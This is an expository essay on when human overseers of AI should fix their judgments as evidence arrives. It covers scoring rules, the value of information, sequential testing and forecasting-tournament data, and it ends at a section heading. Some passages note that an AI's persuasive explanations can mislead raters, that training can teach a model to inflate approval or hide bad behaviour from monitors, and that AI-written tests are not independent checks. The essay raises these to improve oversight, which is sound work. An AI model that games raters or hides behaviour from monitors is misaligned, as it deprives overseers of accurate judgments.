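# When to lock human judgments in AI oversight while evidence keeps arriving

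## What it means to lock a judgment while evidence is still arriving

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people with that duty monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Most of this work is judging whether an answer, a plan or a piece of code is good enough, often before all the relevant evidence is in. Waiting gives the person judging more evidence, but some of it may mislead them, and their judgment may come too late to use. Whoever designs an oversight process therefore has to decide when a judgment becomes final and whether the person who made it may revise it before then.

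Suppose a reviewer at a software company must approve or reject a patch (a small change to a program) that an AI has written. The reviewer reads the code on Monday morning, gets the test results at noon, and in the afternoon reads the AI's own explanation of what the patch does and why it is safe. If the patch goes into the product, a record of how it behaved in use follows weeks later. The reviewer puts the chance that the patch will run for thirty days without causing a fault at 60% after reading the code, 75% after the tests pass and 85% after reading the explanation.

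The reviewer here is the judge, the person (or, in some experiments, another AI model) who assesses an AI system's output or action. The evidence stream is the sequence of information that reaches the judge, in this case the code, the test results, the explanation and the record of use. A provisional judgment is one the judge has recorded but may still revise, as the reviewer did in moving from 60% to 75%. Locking a judgment means fixing the version people use so that later evidence cannot change it. If the company merges the patch into its product based on the 75% judgment, it has locked that judgment at noon, even if the reviewer changes their mind by evening.

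An action can still be undone after the judgment behind it is locked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the EU's AI Act as requiring that overseers be able to reverse or override a system's output. But if the reviewer rolls the patch back after a fault, that is a new decision based on a new judgment. The rollback does not change Monday's judgment or undo any damage the patch has already done.

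A sealed judgment is, more narrowly, one that the judge records before seeing a particular further source and does not revise afterwards. If the reviewer writes down 75% and only then opens the AI's explanation, the 75% is sealed against the explanation, but not against the test results, which came earlier. The sealed judgment need not decide anything. The company could keep the 75% on file, let the reviewer form a second judgment of 85% with the explanation in view, and merge on the 85%. It would then know how far the reviewer moved after reading the explanation, which nobody can reconstruct if the second number overwrites the first.

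### Four protocols

Elicitation is the procedure for asking a person for a judgment, including when and how often to ask. Four protocols cover most of the possibilities.

| Protocol | What the reviewer does | Version that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One early locked judgment | Reads the code, gives an estimate and stops | 60% |
| One late locked judgment | Reads the code, the test results and the explanation before giving any estimate | 85% |
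| A first judgment followed by a single revision | Gives an estimate after the tests, opens the explanation, then answers once more | 85%, with the 75% on record |
| Revision at any time until a closing date | Keeps a running estimate and changes it whenever something new comes in | The estimate at closing, or an average over the whole period |

All four contain a lock somewhere. Open-ended revision only moves it to the closing date.

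The two single-judgment protocols are easy to run, but they record little about how the judge reached the judgment. With one late judgment, a company cannot tell whether its reviewer had doubts about the code that the explanation then dispelled. A single revision reveals such changes, so it suits experiments in which the researcher presents one source between two answers and measures the difference. That difference cannot be attributed to the source alone, because people may also change their answers just by thinking again. A careful experiment therefore needs a comparison group that answers twice and sees nothing new.

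In forecasting tournaments, participants put probabilities on future events and can usually revise them for weeks or months, until a closing date. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how forecasters of varying skill balance reacting too little to news against reacting too much. Under this protocol, unlike the others, an estimate that has stood unchanged for three weeks is ambiguous, because the judge may have looked at the new evidence and found no reason to revise the estimate, or may have stopped looking.

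### What the judgment is for

People can use the same 75% in three ways: to decide whether to act, to give the AI a training signal, and to rate the judge's skill. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes approvals, which authorise a change, from corrective actions, which the system can learn from, and audits, which establish what happened. Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor many cases and eventually retrain the system.

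When a judgment decides an action, it locks when the action is taken. The reviewer's estimate becomes final when the company applies the patch or drops it. Waiting leaves the bug in the product but allows more evidence to arrive, and decision theory can be used to calculate what that evidence is worth. Much also depends on how easily the company can undo the step. Locking early risks little if engineers can withdraw the patch in a minute, but much more if the patch deletes customer records.

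Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement", and they count several training methods among the places where that judgment enters. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe along with related methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind. Human raters look at a language model's outputs, typically comparing different responses, and record which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes outputs with a high predicted reward more likely. Because the reward model substitutes for scarce human attention,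 a limited number of human judgments shapes the language model's behaviour on a great many tasks.

One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the preferences without the reinforcement-learning step. Where a program can verify the output, developers can use the check as the reward. For a patch, the obvious check would be whether it passes tests. Where the output is too hard for an unaided rater, they can show the rater criticisms written by an AI, or have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers in front of a human judge, a method called debate. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers according to written rules, and human judgment enters largely through the choice of those rules. Supervision continues once the model is in service. Shah and colleagues describe layered monitoring, in which an automatic monitor that is cheap to run checks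 everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and more expensive one.

A training judgment locks when developers train on it. They can correct the label the next day, but that alone doesn't remove what the model has learned. Because no customer is waiting for any single label, developers could hold the reviewer's verdicts for a month and see the consequences before training on them. What the label contains is a harder problem than when to lock it. If the AI's explanation moved the reviewer from 75% to 85%, training on the 85% rewards the explanation along with the code, and the model may learn to write explanations that raise that number. Shah and colleagues raise a related worry that training on a monitor's verdicts may teach the system to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. A judgment that works well for blocking an action can therefore be a poor one to train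 on.

To rate the judge, the estimate must be locked before anyone knows the outcome, which is a stricter condition than either of the other uses requires. Otherwise, the reviewer could change the estimate after the thirty days to match what happened. Which estimate to use depends on what the company wants to measure. The one from before the explanation is evidence about the reviewer's own skill at reading code and tests, while the one from afterwards is evidence about the reviewer and the AI together.

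The company can lock the judgment at a different time for each of the three uses. For example, it could rate its reviewer on the noon estimate, merge on the afternoon estimate, and wait until the end of the month to send a label to the training team.

### Where the later evidence comes from

More evidence can come from independent checks, arguments by the AI being judged, or the consequences themselves, and a judge should trust these sources to very different degrees.

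An independent check is one whose result the AI under review does not control, such as the company's own test suite or a second reviewer who has not spoken to the first. If the AI wrote the tests as well as the patch, passing results are closer to the AI's own claim that the patch works than to a check on it, and the reviewer should treat them that way. A second reviewer who has seen the first one's verdict may not be independent either, because that verdict could influence theirs.

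The AI's explanation is an argument from the system being judged. It can be very useful, for example by pointing the reviewer to the three lines that matter in a patch of two thousand. But the model's training may have favoured whatever human raters approved of, and what persuades a rater isn't necessarily true. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might simply defer to the AI every time. This leads to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. A reviewer who discounts everything the AI writes will instead make the error of under-reliance, which means rejecting its answer when it is right.

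An assessment made before the consequences of a decision are known is a foresight judgment, and one made after they are known, or after someone has simulated them, is a hindsight judgment. Consequences are useful evidence because they are what the reviewer was trying to predict, but waiting for them has two problems. First, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether approval was reasonable, since a careless patch may run for thirty days without trouble by luck, and a sound one may fail because another team changed something next to it. Second, the decision determines which consequences anyone sees. If the reviewer rejects the patch, there will be no record of its use, and nobody will learn whether the rejection was a mistake.

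### Judgments as probabilities, and how to score them

A recorded "approve" doesn't show whether the reviewer was nearly certain or barely persuaded, and it leaves out any revision too small to change the verdict. In much of the research on changing judgments, participants therefore give probabilities.

One property to look for in them is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A reviewer is well calibrated if, of the patches they give a 75% chance of running without a fault, about 75% do. The meteorologist Glenn Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale.

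Calibration alone is not enough, though. If three days in ten are rainy, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. They describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

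Brier's paper introduced a score that responds to both. For n forecasts, each of which spreads its probability over r possible outcomes, the Brier score is

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − oᵢⱼ)²

where fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gave to outcome j, and oᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The score measures error, so lower is better. It runs from 0, for complete confidence in what happened, to 2, for complete confidence in what did not.

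On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of p for "yes" scores 2(1 − p)² if the answer is yes and 2p² if it is no. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way, which is a useful baseline for someone who has no idea. The reviewer's 75% scores 0.125 if the patch runs cleanly and 1.125 if it causes a fault. Many authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every score and puts the 50% forecast at 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses this shorter form.

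In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored better, at 0.19, because they distinguished wet occasions from dry ones.

Brier had a further concern, which was that forecasters might shade their forecasts to suit the score, a practice he called "hedging" or "playing the system". A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the reviewer believes the chance of a clean run is q but reports p. The expected score is

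q · 2(1 − p)² + (1 − q) · 2p² = 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report. The other is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the reviewer gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting q. If the reviewer's belief is 75%, reporting 75% gives an expected score of 0.375, and reporting 100% gives 0.5.

Rules that look just as sensible can fail this test. Suppose the company instead penalized its reviewer by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a clean run as 1 and a fault as 0. If the reviewer again believed a clean run was 75% likely, the honest report would bring an average penalty of 0.375, while a report of 100% would bring only 0.25. A reviewer who understood the rule would claim certainty about every patch that seemed more likely than not to work.

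Propriety assumes that the judge cares only about the score. A reviewer whose estimate also decides whether the patch ships may want it to ship or fear blame if it fails, and the Brier score does not correct for either motive. This is one practical reason to separate the estimate used to rate the judge from the one that triggers the action.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. Different lock times raise the same problem. If two reviewers assess the same fifty patches, but one locks after reading the code and the other after seeing the test results, the difference between their scores reflects both their skill and the information they had. When a judge revises an estimate several times, the scorer must also decide which of the recorded estimates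 should count and for how much.

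## What waiting for more evidence is worth to an ideal judge

In decision theory, an ideal judge assigns a definite probability to every relevant possibility, revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No human reviewer works like this, but the idealisation helps to sort the reasons for locking a judgment early. Even an ideal judge should stop waiting at some point if waiting has drawbacks. Without them, an ideal judge never gains by stopping, so the case for an early lock has to rest on a defect in the actual judge or in the evidence.

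The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of an ideal judge's decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson that later writers neglected.

### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal judge

This example uses the software patch again, with slightly different numbers. The patch is sound if it would run for thirty days without causing a fault, and faulty otherwise. Before the tests, the reviewer puts the chance that it is sound at 0.7. The test suite passes 90% of sound patches and 30% of faulty ones. Approving a sound patch is worth +1 to the company, approving a faulty one is worth −3, and rejecting either is worth 0.

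If the reviewer has to decide without the tests, approval has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so rejection is better, with a payoff of 0.

If the reviewer waits for the tests, the chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the patch is sound rises to 0.63/0.72 = 0.875 after a pass and falls to 0.07/0.28 = 0.25 after a failure. Approval has a positive expected payoff only when this probability is above 0.75, so the reviewer approves after a pass, with an expected payoff of 0.5, and rejects after a failure, with a payoff of 0. Before the results are known, the expected payoff of this plan is 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. The best expected payoff without the tests is 0, so the tests are worth 0.36, compared with 0.7 for perfect tests. The reviewer should wait only if the delay would reduce the expected payoff by less than 0.36.

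Good's proof generalises this calculation. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents the proof as changing the order of two operations, adding up payoffs and picking the best action. The table splits each action's expected payoff by test result.

| Action | Part from a pass | Part from a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | +0.36 | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action in each column | +0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |

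A judge who decides now must choose one row and take its total. A judge who waits can choose the better entry in each column. In symbols, let Kᵢ be the possible states of the world, eₖ the possible results, Aⱼ the available actions and U the payoff. Each cell of the table is

g(k, j) = Σᵢ Pr(Kᵢ) Pr(eₖ | Kᵢ) U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ)

1. Deciding now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j), because the results of the experiment have probabilities that sum to one in every state, and splitting the payoff among them changes nothing.
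2. Deciding later is worth Σₖ Pr(eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ Pr(Kᵢ | eₖ) U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ). Bayes' rule turns Pr(eₖ) Pr(Kᵢ | eₖ) into Pr(Kᵢ) Pr(eₖ | Kᵢ), so this equals Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).
3. Let A* be the best action now. For every result, the best action given that result does at least as well as A*. Adding up over the results, deciding later is worth at least as much as deciding now.

Waiting is strictly better if some possible result would make another action better than A*. Evidence that cannot change the decision is worth nothing to the person deciding. With these payoffs, the test matters only if the reviewer's initial probability is between 0.5 and about 0.95. Below that range, approval would lose on average even after a pass, and above it, the reviewer would approve even after a failure.

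The same test can still help someone who wants an accurate forecast. Reporting a probability is also an action, with the Brier score as its penalty, so Good's theorem covers it. For the reviewer who starts at 0.7, the expected Brier score falls from 0.42 to 0.72 × 0.21875 + 0.28 × 0.375, or about 0.26. For a reviewer who starts at 0.97, it falls from about 0.058 to 0.052, even though the patch is merged whatever the test shows. A company could therefore reasonably merge such a patch at once and still let its reviewer revise the forecast until noon.

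### How an ideal judge's estimate moves

Before the test, the reviewer knows that the estimate will go to 0.875 with probability 0.72 and to 0.25 with probability 0.28. The average of the two is 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, exactly where the estimate already stands. This holds for any evidence, because

Σₖ Pr(eₖ) Pr(K | eₖ) = Σₖ Pr(K and eₖ) = Pr(K)

For an ideal judge, today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which makes the sequence of probabilities a martingale. A reviewer who expects to be 85% confident, on average, after reading the AI's explanation should already be 85% confident. If the reviewer's estimate reliably rises whatever the explanation contains, the reviewer is responding to something other than evidence.

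The martingale property means that the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by probability, equals the current estimate. The estimate can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Here it has a 72% chance of rising, but the average stays the same because the possible fall is much larger than the possible rise.

A long run of small moves in one direction can be rational for the same reason. Suppose the company merges the patch when the chance of thirty clean days is 70%, and the risk of a fault is the same on each day that the patch is still running cleanly. The chance of completing the month rises to about 79% after ten clean days and about 89% after twenty. Anyone could have predicted that the estimate would probably rise by about a point each day. But each day there was also a chance of about 1.2% that it would drop to zero, which is just enough to balance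 the expected gain. An auditor who looked only at successful patches would see a reviewer who seemed slow to respond to evidence. To tell whether the reviewer was slow or updating correctly, the auditor would need to include the patches that failed.

The martingale property also links the size of the moves to how much the judge learns. The test changes the estimate by 0.175 or by 0.45, and the expected squared change is 0.72 × 0.175² + 0.28 × 0.45² = 0.07875. Twice that is 0.1575, which equals the fall in the expected Brier score. Moves larger than the eventual gain in certainty justifies are therefore a sign of overreaction, which researchers can test for in real forecasters.

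Correct updating also limits how often a judge can get the answer they wanted by continuing to ask for evidence. Suppose the reviewer at 0.7 would like to approve, and decides to keep testing until the estimate reaches 0.95. If they update correctly, the chance of ever getting there is at most 0.7/0.95, or about 74%. A higher chance would push the average of their future estimates above 0.7, but that average has to equal their current estimate.

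Skyrms extends Good's theorem to cases where the judge learns something they cannot put into words, and even to cases where they only think harder about the problem. The judge must trust the process, which means that if they suppose they will end up at 0.8, their probability now, given that supposition, must also be 0.8. A reviewer has reason to do a free second reading of the code if they trust it in this way, but not if they expect to be tired and careless by then.

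### Putting a price on delay

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard method was to choose a number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000, and count the wins. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that a Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see much earlier that one design was clearly superior, and that the remaining firings were a waste. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then government statisticians, could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald.

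Wald's answer was to make stopping part of the test. After each observation the judge accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or pays for another observation. Let p be the probability that the patch is sound, and measure losses against what a judge who knew the truth would have earned. Approving a faulty patch then loses 3, and rejecting a sound one loses 1. If another test costs c in delay, the smallest expected loss J(p) satisfies

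J(p) = min { 3(1 − p), p, c + E[J(p′)] }

where p′ is the probability after the next result. The three terms are the expected losses from approving now, rejecting now and waiting. Because J appears on both sides, the value of waiting includes the right to wait again. The solution has a simple form, with one threshold above which the judge approves, another below which they reject, and a region between them in which they continue.

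With one test left and a delay penalty of 0.1, the reviewer should wait if the estimate is between about 0.56 and 0.91. Doubling the penalty narrows the range to 0.61–0.86. If the estimate is 0.7, the reviewer should wait in both cases. A pass would raise that estimate to 0.875, and a second test, independent of the first and equally informative, would then be worth 0.175. That justifies waiting if the penalty is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2.

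A judge who looks only one test ahead can stop too soon. If a reviewer's estimate is 0.5, a single pass raises it only to 0.75, where approving and rejecting are equally good, so one more test seems worthless. But two passes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.9. Testing once, and again only after a pass, is worth 0.27 and has an expected delay cost of 0.16. So a reviewer should consider what a series of further tests could show, even when no single test could settle the matter.

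*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) also gives a version that needs no prior probability. The judge keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than the other does. Each pass multiplies the ratio for "sound" over "faulty" by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each failure divides it by 7. If the company will tolerate approving 5% of faulty patches and rejecting 10% of sound ones, the judge approves once the ratio reaches roughly 0.90/0.05 = 18 and rejects once it falls to roughly 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Three passes give a ratio of 27, so the judge approves the patch. Two failures give 1/49, so the judge rejects it, but a single failure gives 1/7, which is not low enough. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations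 on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

Locking every judgment at the same hour makes the reviewer wait on patches that are obviously good or bad, and cuts off review of the doubtful ones when more evidence would help most. A rule that locks each judgment when the estimate crosses a threshold lets the reviewer settle the obvious cases early and wait for more evidence on the doubtful ones.

The optimality proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the judge knows how often each kind of patch passes. Running the same test suite twice on the same patch gives the judge almost no new information, and a judge who counted both passes as independent evidence would approve too early. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) characterised the best rule under much more general assumptions about the observations and their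 cost. That rule still compares acting now with continuing, but the thresholds may be much harder to calculate.

### When an action cannot be undone

Wald's judge makes one final choice. In practice, a company may be able to merge a patch and remove it later, in which case approval doesn't have to wait for the evidence.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher modeled the choice between preserving and developing a piece of land. The owners can preserve it now and develop it later, but development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. If the owners hold off and learn the true benefits before the second period, their expected benefit in that period is E[max(preserve, develop)]. If they settle the second period's use on today's information, it is max(E[preserve],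 E[develop]). The difference is never negative and has the same form as Good's theorem. Economists call it the quasi-option value, and Fisher describes it as the value of information given that the owners have not yet committed themselves. It is zero if they will learn nothing by waiting, or if they have already developed the land and can no longer use what they learn.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. If it does, waiting and then keeping the forest yields 320, while clearing it yields 140. If it doesn't, keeping it yields 60, and clearing it still yields 140. Planners who wait can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, but planners who clear it immediately lose the chance of 320 before they know whether the information is there.

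This argument is weaker when the act can be reversed. Suppose a faulty patch does its damage only after the test results are in. The company could merge the patch immediately and roll it back if the tests fail, which loses r. Its expected payoff is then 0.36 − 0.28r, because the tests fail 28% of the time. Waiting gives 0.36 − c, where c is the loss from delay. If c is 0.1, merging first is better as long as r is less than about 0.36. If the patch deletes customer records that nobody can restore, a rollback achieves nothing, so merging first is worth −0.2 and the company should wait.

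Most cases fall between these two. The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back as a different kind of forest. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum essay, also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and adds that delay often reduces the benefits of acting or removes the chance to act.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, governments that delay may avoid spending money they could never recover, but warming continues in the meantime. If attackers are already using the hole that the patch would close, "not yet" has permanent consequences too, so the reviewer cannot treat it as the cautious default.

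There is little evidence on how much the option to wait is worth in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. A similar caution seems sensible for oversight. If the company has misjudged the cost of a faulty patch by a factor of two, carefully calculating the value of waiting will not make up for the error.

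### When more information makes a judge worse off

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" because some of its premises can fail. One premise is that the evidence is free, meaning that it has no price and that gathering it does not change the thing in question. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and lights it to make sure it is dry. Running a patch on the live customer database to see whether it deletes anything would be the same kind of test.

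The judge must also interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose the AI wrote the tests as well as the patch, and 90% of both faulty and sound patches pass. A reviewer who still believes that only 30% of faulty patches pass will approve after every pass. The company's true expected payoff is then 0.63 − 3 × 0.27 = −0.18, which is worse than rejecting the patch unread, yet the reviewer still calculates that the test is worth 0.36. Good's theorem concerns the value the judge calculates beforehand, so it doesn't guarantee a benefit when the judge is wrong about the source. The risk is greatest when an interested party selects the evidence.

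A judge may foresee such a failure. According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that judges are certain they will update correctly and then choose the best action. Suppose the reviewer gives a probability h to being so impressed by the test report that they would approve the patch whatever the report showed. Reading the report is then worth 0.36(1 − h) − 0.2h, which is negative once h exceeds about 0.64. Above that threshold, the reviewer would do better to reject the patch without opening the report. This decision is rational because it maximises expected payoff, given the reviewer's estimate of their own weakness.

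Other people can also use a judge's information against the judge. Suppose 80% of patches are sound when their author expects the reviewer to judge the code alone. Approving them all is worth 0.2 per patch. Once the author learns that the reviewer will wait for a particular test suite, they put effort into passing those tests. The share of sound patches drops to 60%, and sound and faulty patches pass equally often. A reviewer who understands this will reject everything and earn 0. The reviewer has reasoned correctly, but would have done better if the author had believed the reviewer would never look at the tests.

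Some stranger cases in which an agent would turn down free information depend on which theory of rationality one accepts. Skyrms gives one for evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if they predicted that you would take it alone. Suppose the predictor offers you a look inside the closed box before you choose, and is just as reliable with people who receive this offer. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to look, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and being someone who takes both is evidence that the million is not there. Decision theories that count only what an action causes avoid this result in the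 standard version of the problem.

In 2008, the philosophers and statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published cases that include judges who don't have one definite probability. Suppose a reviewer is confident that exactly 80% of patches are sound, and a new monitoring model approves half of all patches. The reviewer has no idea how the monitor's verdicts relate to soundness. Perhaps every patch it approves is sound, along with 60% of those it rejects. Or perhaps every patch it rejects is sound, along with 60% of those it approves. After either verdict, the probability that the patch is sound could therefore be anything from 0.6 to 1. This change from a precise estimate to a range, whichever verdict arrives, is called dilation.

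A cautious reviewer who ranks actions by their worst expected payoff would approve before hearing the verdict, for an expected 0.2. After hearing it, they would reject, because at 0.6 approval loses 0.6 on average. Since they know this in advance, they would give up almost 0.2 in expected payoff to avoid hearing the verdict. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) likewise argues that someone who represents uncertainty as a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information.

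People disagree about whether such a reviewer is rational. A defender of definite probabilities would blame the worst-case rule and say that someone who knows nothing about the monitor should stay at 0.8 after either verdict. But a reviewer who does reason cautiously can easily avoid the problem by locking the approval before the monitor reports.

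## How forecasters in tournaments revise their judgments

If people revise their judgments badly, locking those judgments early could protect them from their own mistakes. Much of the evidence on how well people revise comes from forecasting tournaments. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored one such tournament. The winning research team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to answer geopolitical questions, such as whether an event would happen by a given date.

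Atanasov and colleagues analysed 515 of these forecasters on 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months. The forecasters worked alone, could not see one another's estimates and could revise their own at any time. The organisers scored each day's standing forecast with the Brier score and ranked the forecasters by it, but the gift certificates they paid did not depend on accuracy.

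The analysis describes each forecaster by three habits: frequency, magnitude and confirmation. Suppose someone puts the chance of an event at 25%, later re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Frequency is the number of forecasts per question, counting the first but not the re-entered one, which makes three. Magnitude is the average size of the changes, which is 28 points for changes of 20 and 36. Confirmation is the share of all forecasts that re-enter the previous number, which is one in four. Participants could revise as often as they liked, but the average participant made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision. That participant changed by 20 points at a time and confirmed with 19% of their forecasts.

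### How the three habits relate to accuracy

A dramatic event can cause both a large revision and a bad score, so comparing the two on the same question would prove little. Atanasov and colleagues therefore randomly split each forecaster's questions in half, measured the habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different divisions. The habits were very stable between halves, with correlations of 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for confirmation and 0.79 for magnitude, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

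An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted Brier score of 0.36. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is one standard deviation below or above average and the other two stay at average.

| Habit | Low value | Brier score | High value | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (forecasts per question) | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Magnitude (points per change) | 10 | 0.33 | 31 | 0.39 |
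| Confirmation (share of forecasts) | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The more accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Forecasters who revised more often than the median and in smaller steps had an average Brier score of 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who revised less often and in larger steps. Most of that gap came from discrimination (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't), and a smaller part came from calibration.

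Confirming a forecast by re-entering the same probability had almost no correlation with accuracy by itself. Frequent confirmation is linked to lower accuracy only when the model compares people who revise equally often, and that link is no longer distinguishable from zero once the model includes tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. An oversight process therefore has little reason to discourage confirmations, and it has one good reason to collect them, since a reviewer who re-enters 75% has at least returned to the question.

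### First forecasts and last forecasts

Revising in small steps and revising often seem to be signs of different strengths. Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecast on a question separately, in standard deviations relative to other forecasters on that question. People whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller than average had first forecasts that were 0.12 better, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 better. How often people revised had no measurable relation to the accuracy of their first forecast, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last, which was 0.18 better for each standard deviation increase in frequency.

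A small revision is mainly a sign that the forecaster's first estimate was good. Someone who starts at 90% when the evidence supports 30% needs to make a large revision, and advice to take small steps would keep them wrong for longer. Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate than the others at the start, but they were more accurate by the end.

People who revise often score better partly because their last forecast is likely to have been made later, when more was known. In a model of individual forecasts, the standardised score was 0.73 better at a question's close than at its opening, while each additional forecast by the same person improved it by only about 0.01. Frequent revisers still had an advantage of roughly 0.1 after adjustment for timing. Having a recent forecast seems to matter far more than having made many, so a company that doesn't need its reviewer's estimate until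 Friday may get most of the benefit from one careful estimate made that day.

Forecasters chose how often to revise, so the cause of the remaining advantage is unclear. Frequent revisers also logged in more, followed more links to news stories, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Paying more attention may have made them both more accurate and more likely to revise. If so, requiring an inattentive reviewer to submit a new number every day would do little to improve accuracy.

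The questions may also have favoured forecasters who revised in small steps. On 73% of the questions the researchers could classify, timing mattered and the status quo held, so forecasters could improve their scores simply by lowering their estimates of the chance of change as the deadline approached. On the other questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was about a third as strong and no longer statistically significant, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included.

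At the end of each season, the organisers named the most accurate 2% of participants superforecasters and invited them to work in teams. The 175 superforecasters in the data made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and their average revision was 11 points, compared with 20. Among superforecasters, those who made smaller revisions tended to score better, and this relation was about as strong as among ordinary forecasters. The relation between how often they revised and how well they scored was a third weaker than among ordinary forecasters, and the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that extra revisions bring diminishing returns and might eventually do harm.

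### Whether forecasters moved too little

The tournament included one randomised treatment. About half the participants took an hour of training in using base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining conflicting sources and revising in response to news. The training improved accuracy by 8–10%. Trained forecasters' revisions were also about 12% smaller and about 15% more frequent, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance.

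The training included no general advice to make small revisions, but Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of its effect on accuracy to smaller revisions (uncertainty interval 9% to 55%). That share is less certain than the training's overall effect because the researchers randomised who took the course, not how much they revised their forecasts. Attention to base rates could have improved the first forecasts, which would then have needed less correction.

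To test whether larger revisions would have improved people's scores, the researchers rescaled everyone's revisions and scored the last forecast again. For example, the series of forecasts 25%, 45%, 9% becomes 25%, 51%, 4.2% with changes 30% larger, and 25%, 39%, 13.8% with changes 30% smaller. Enlarging all revisions by 20–30% improved the average score by only 0.3%, while shrinking them worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger changes and 25% from smaller ones.

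On this evidence, people react slightly too little to news, but correcting for this is hardly worth the effort. Choosing good forecasters matters much more, since those who revised their forecasts in small steps had an average last-forecast score of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for those who revised in large steps (lower is better).

### Comparing movement with the reduction in uncertainty

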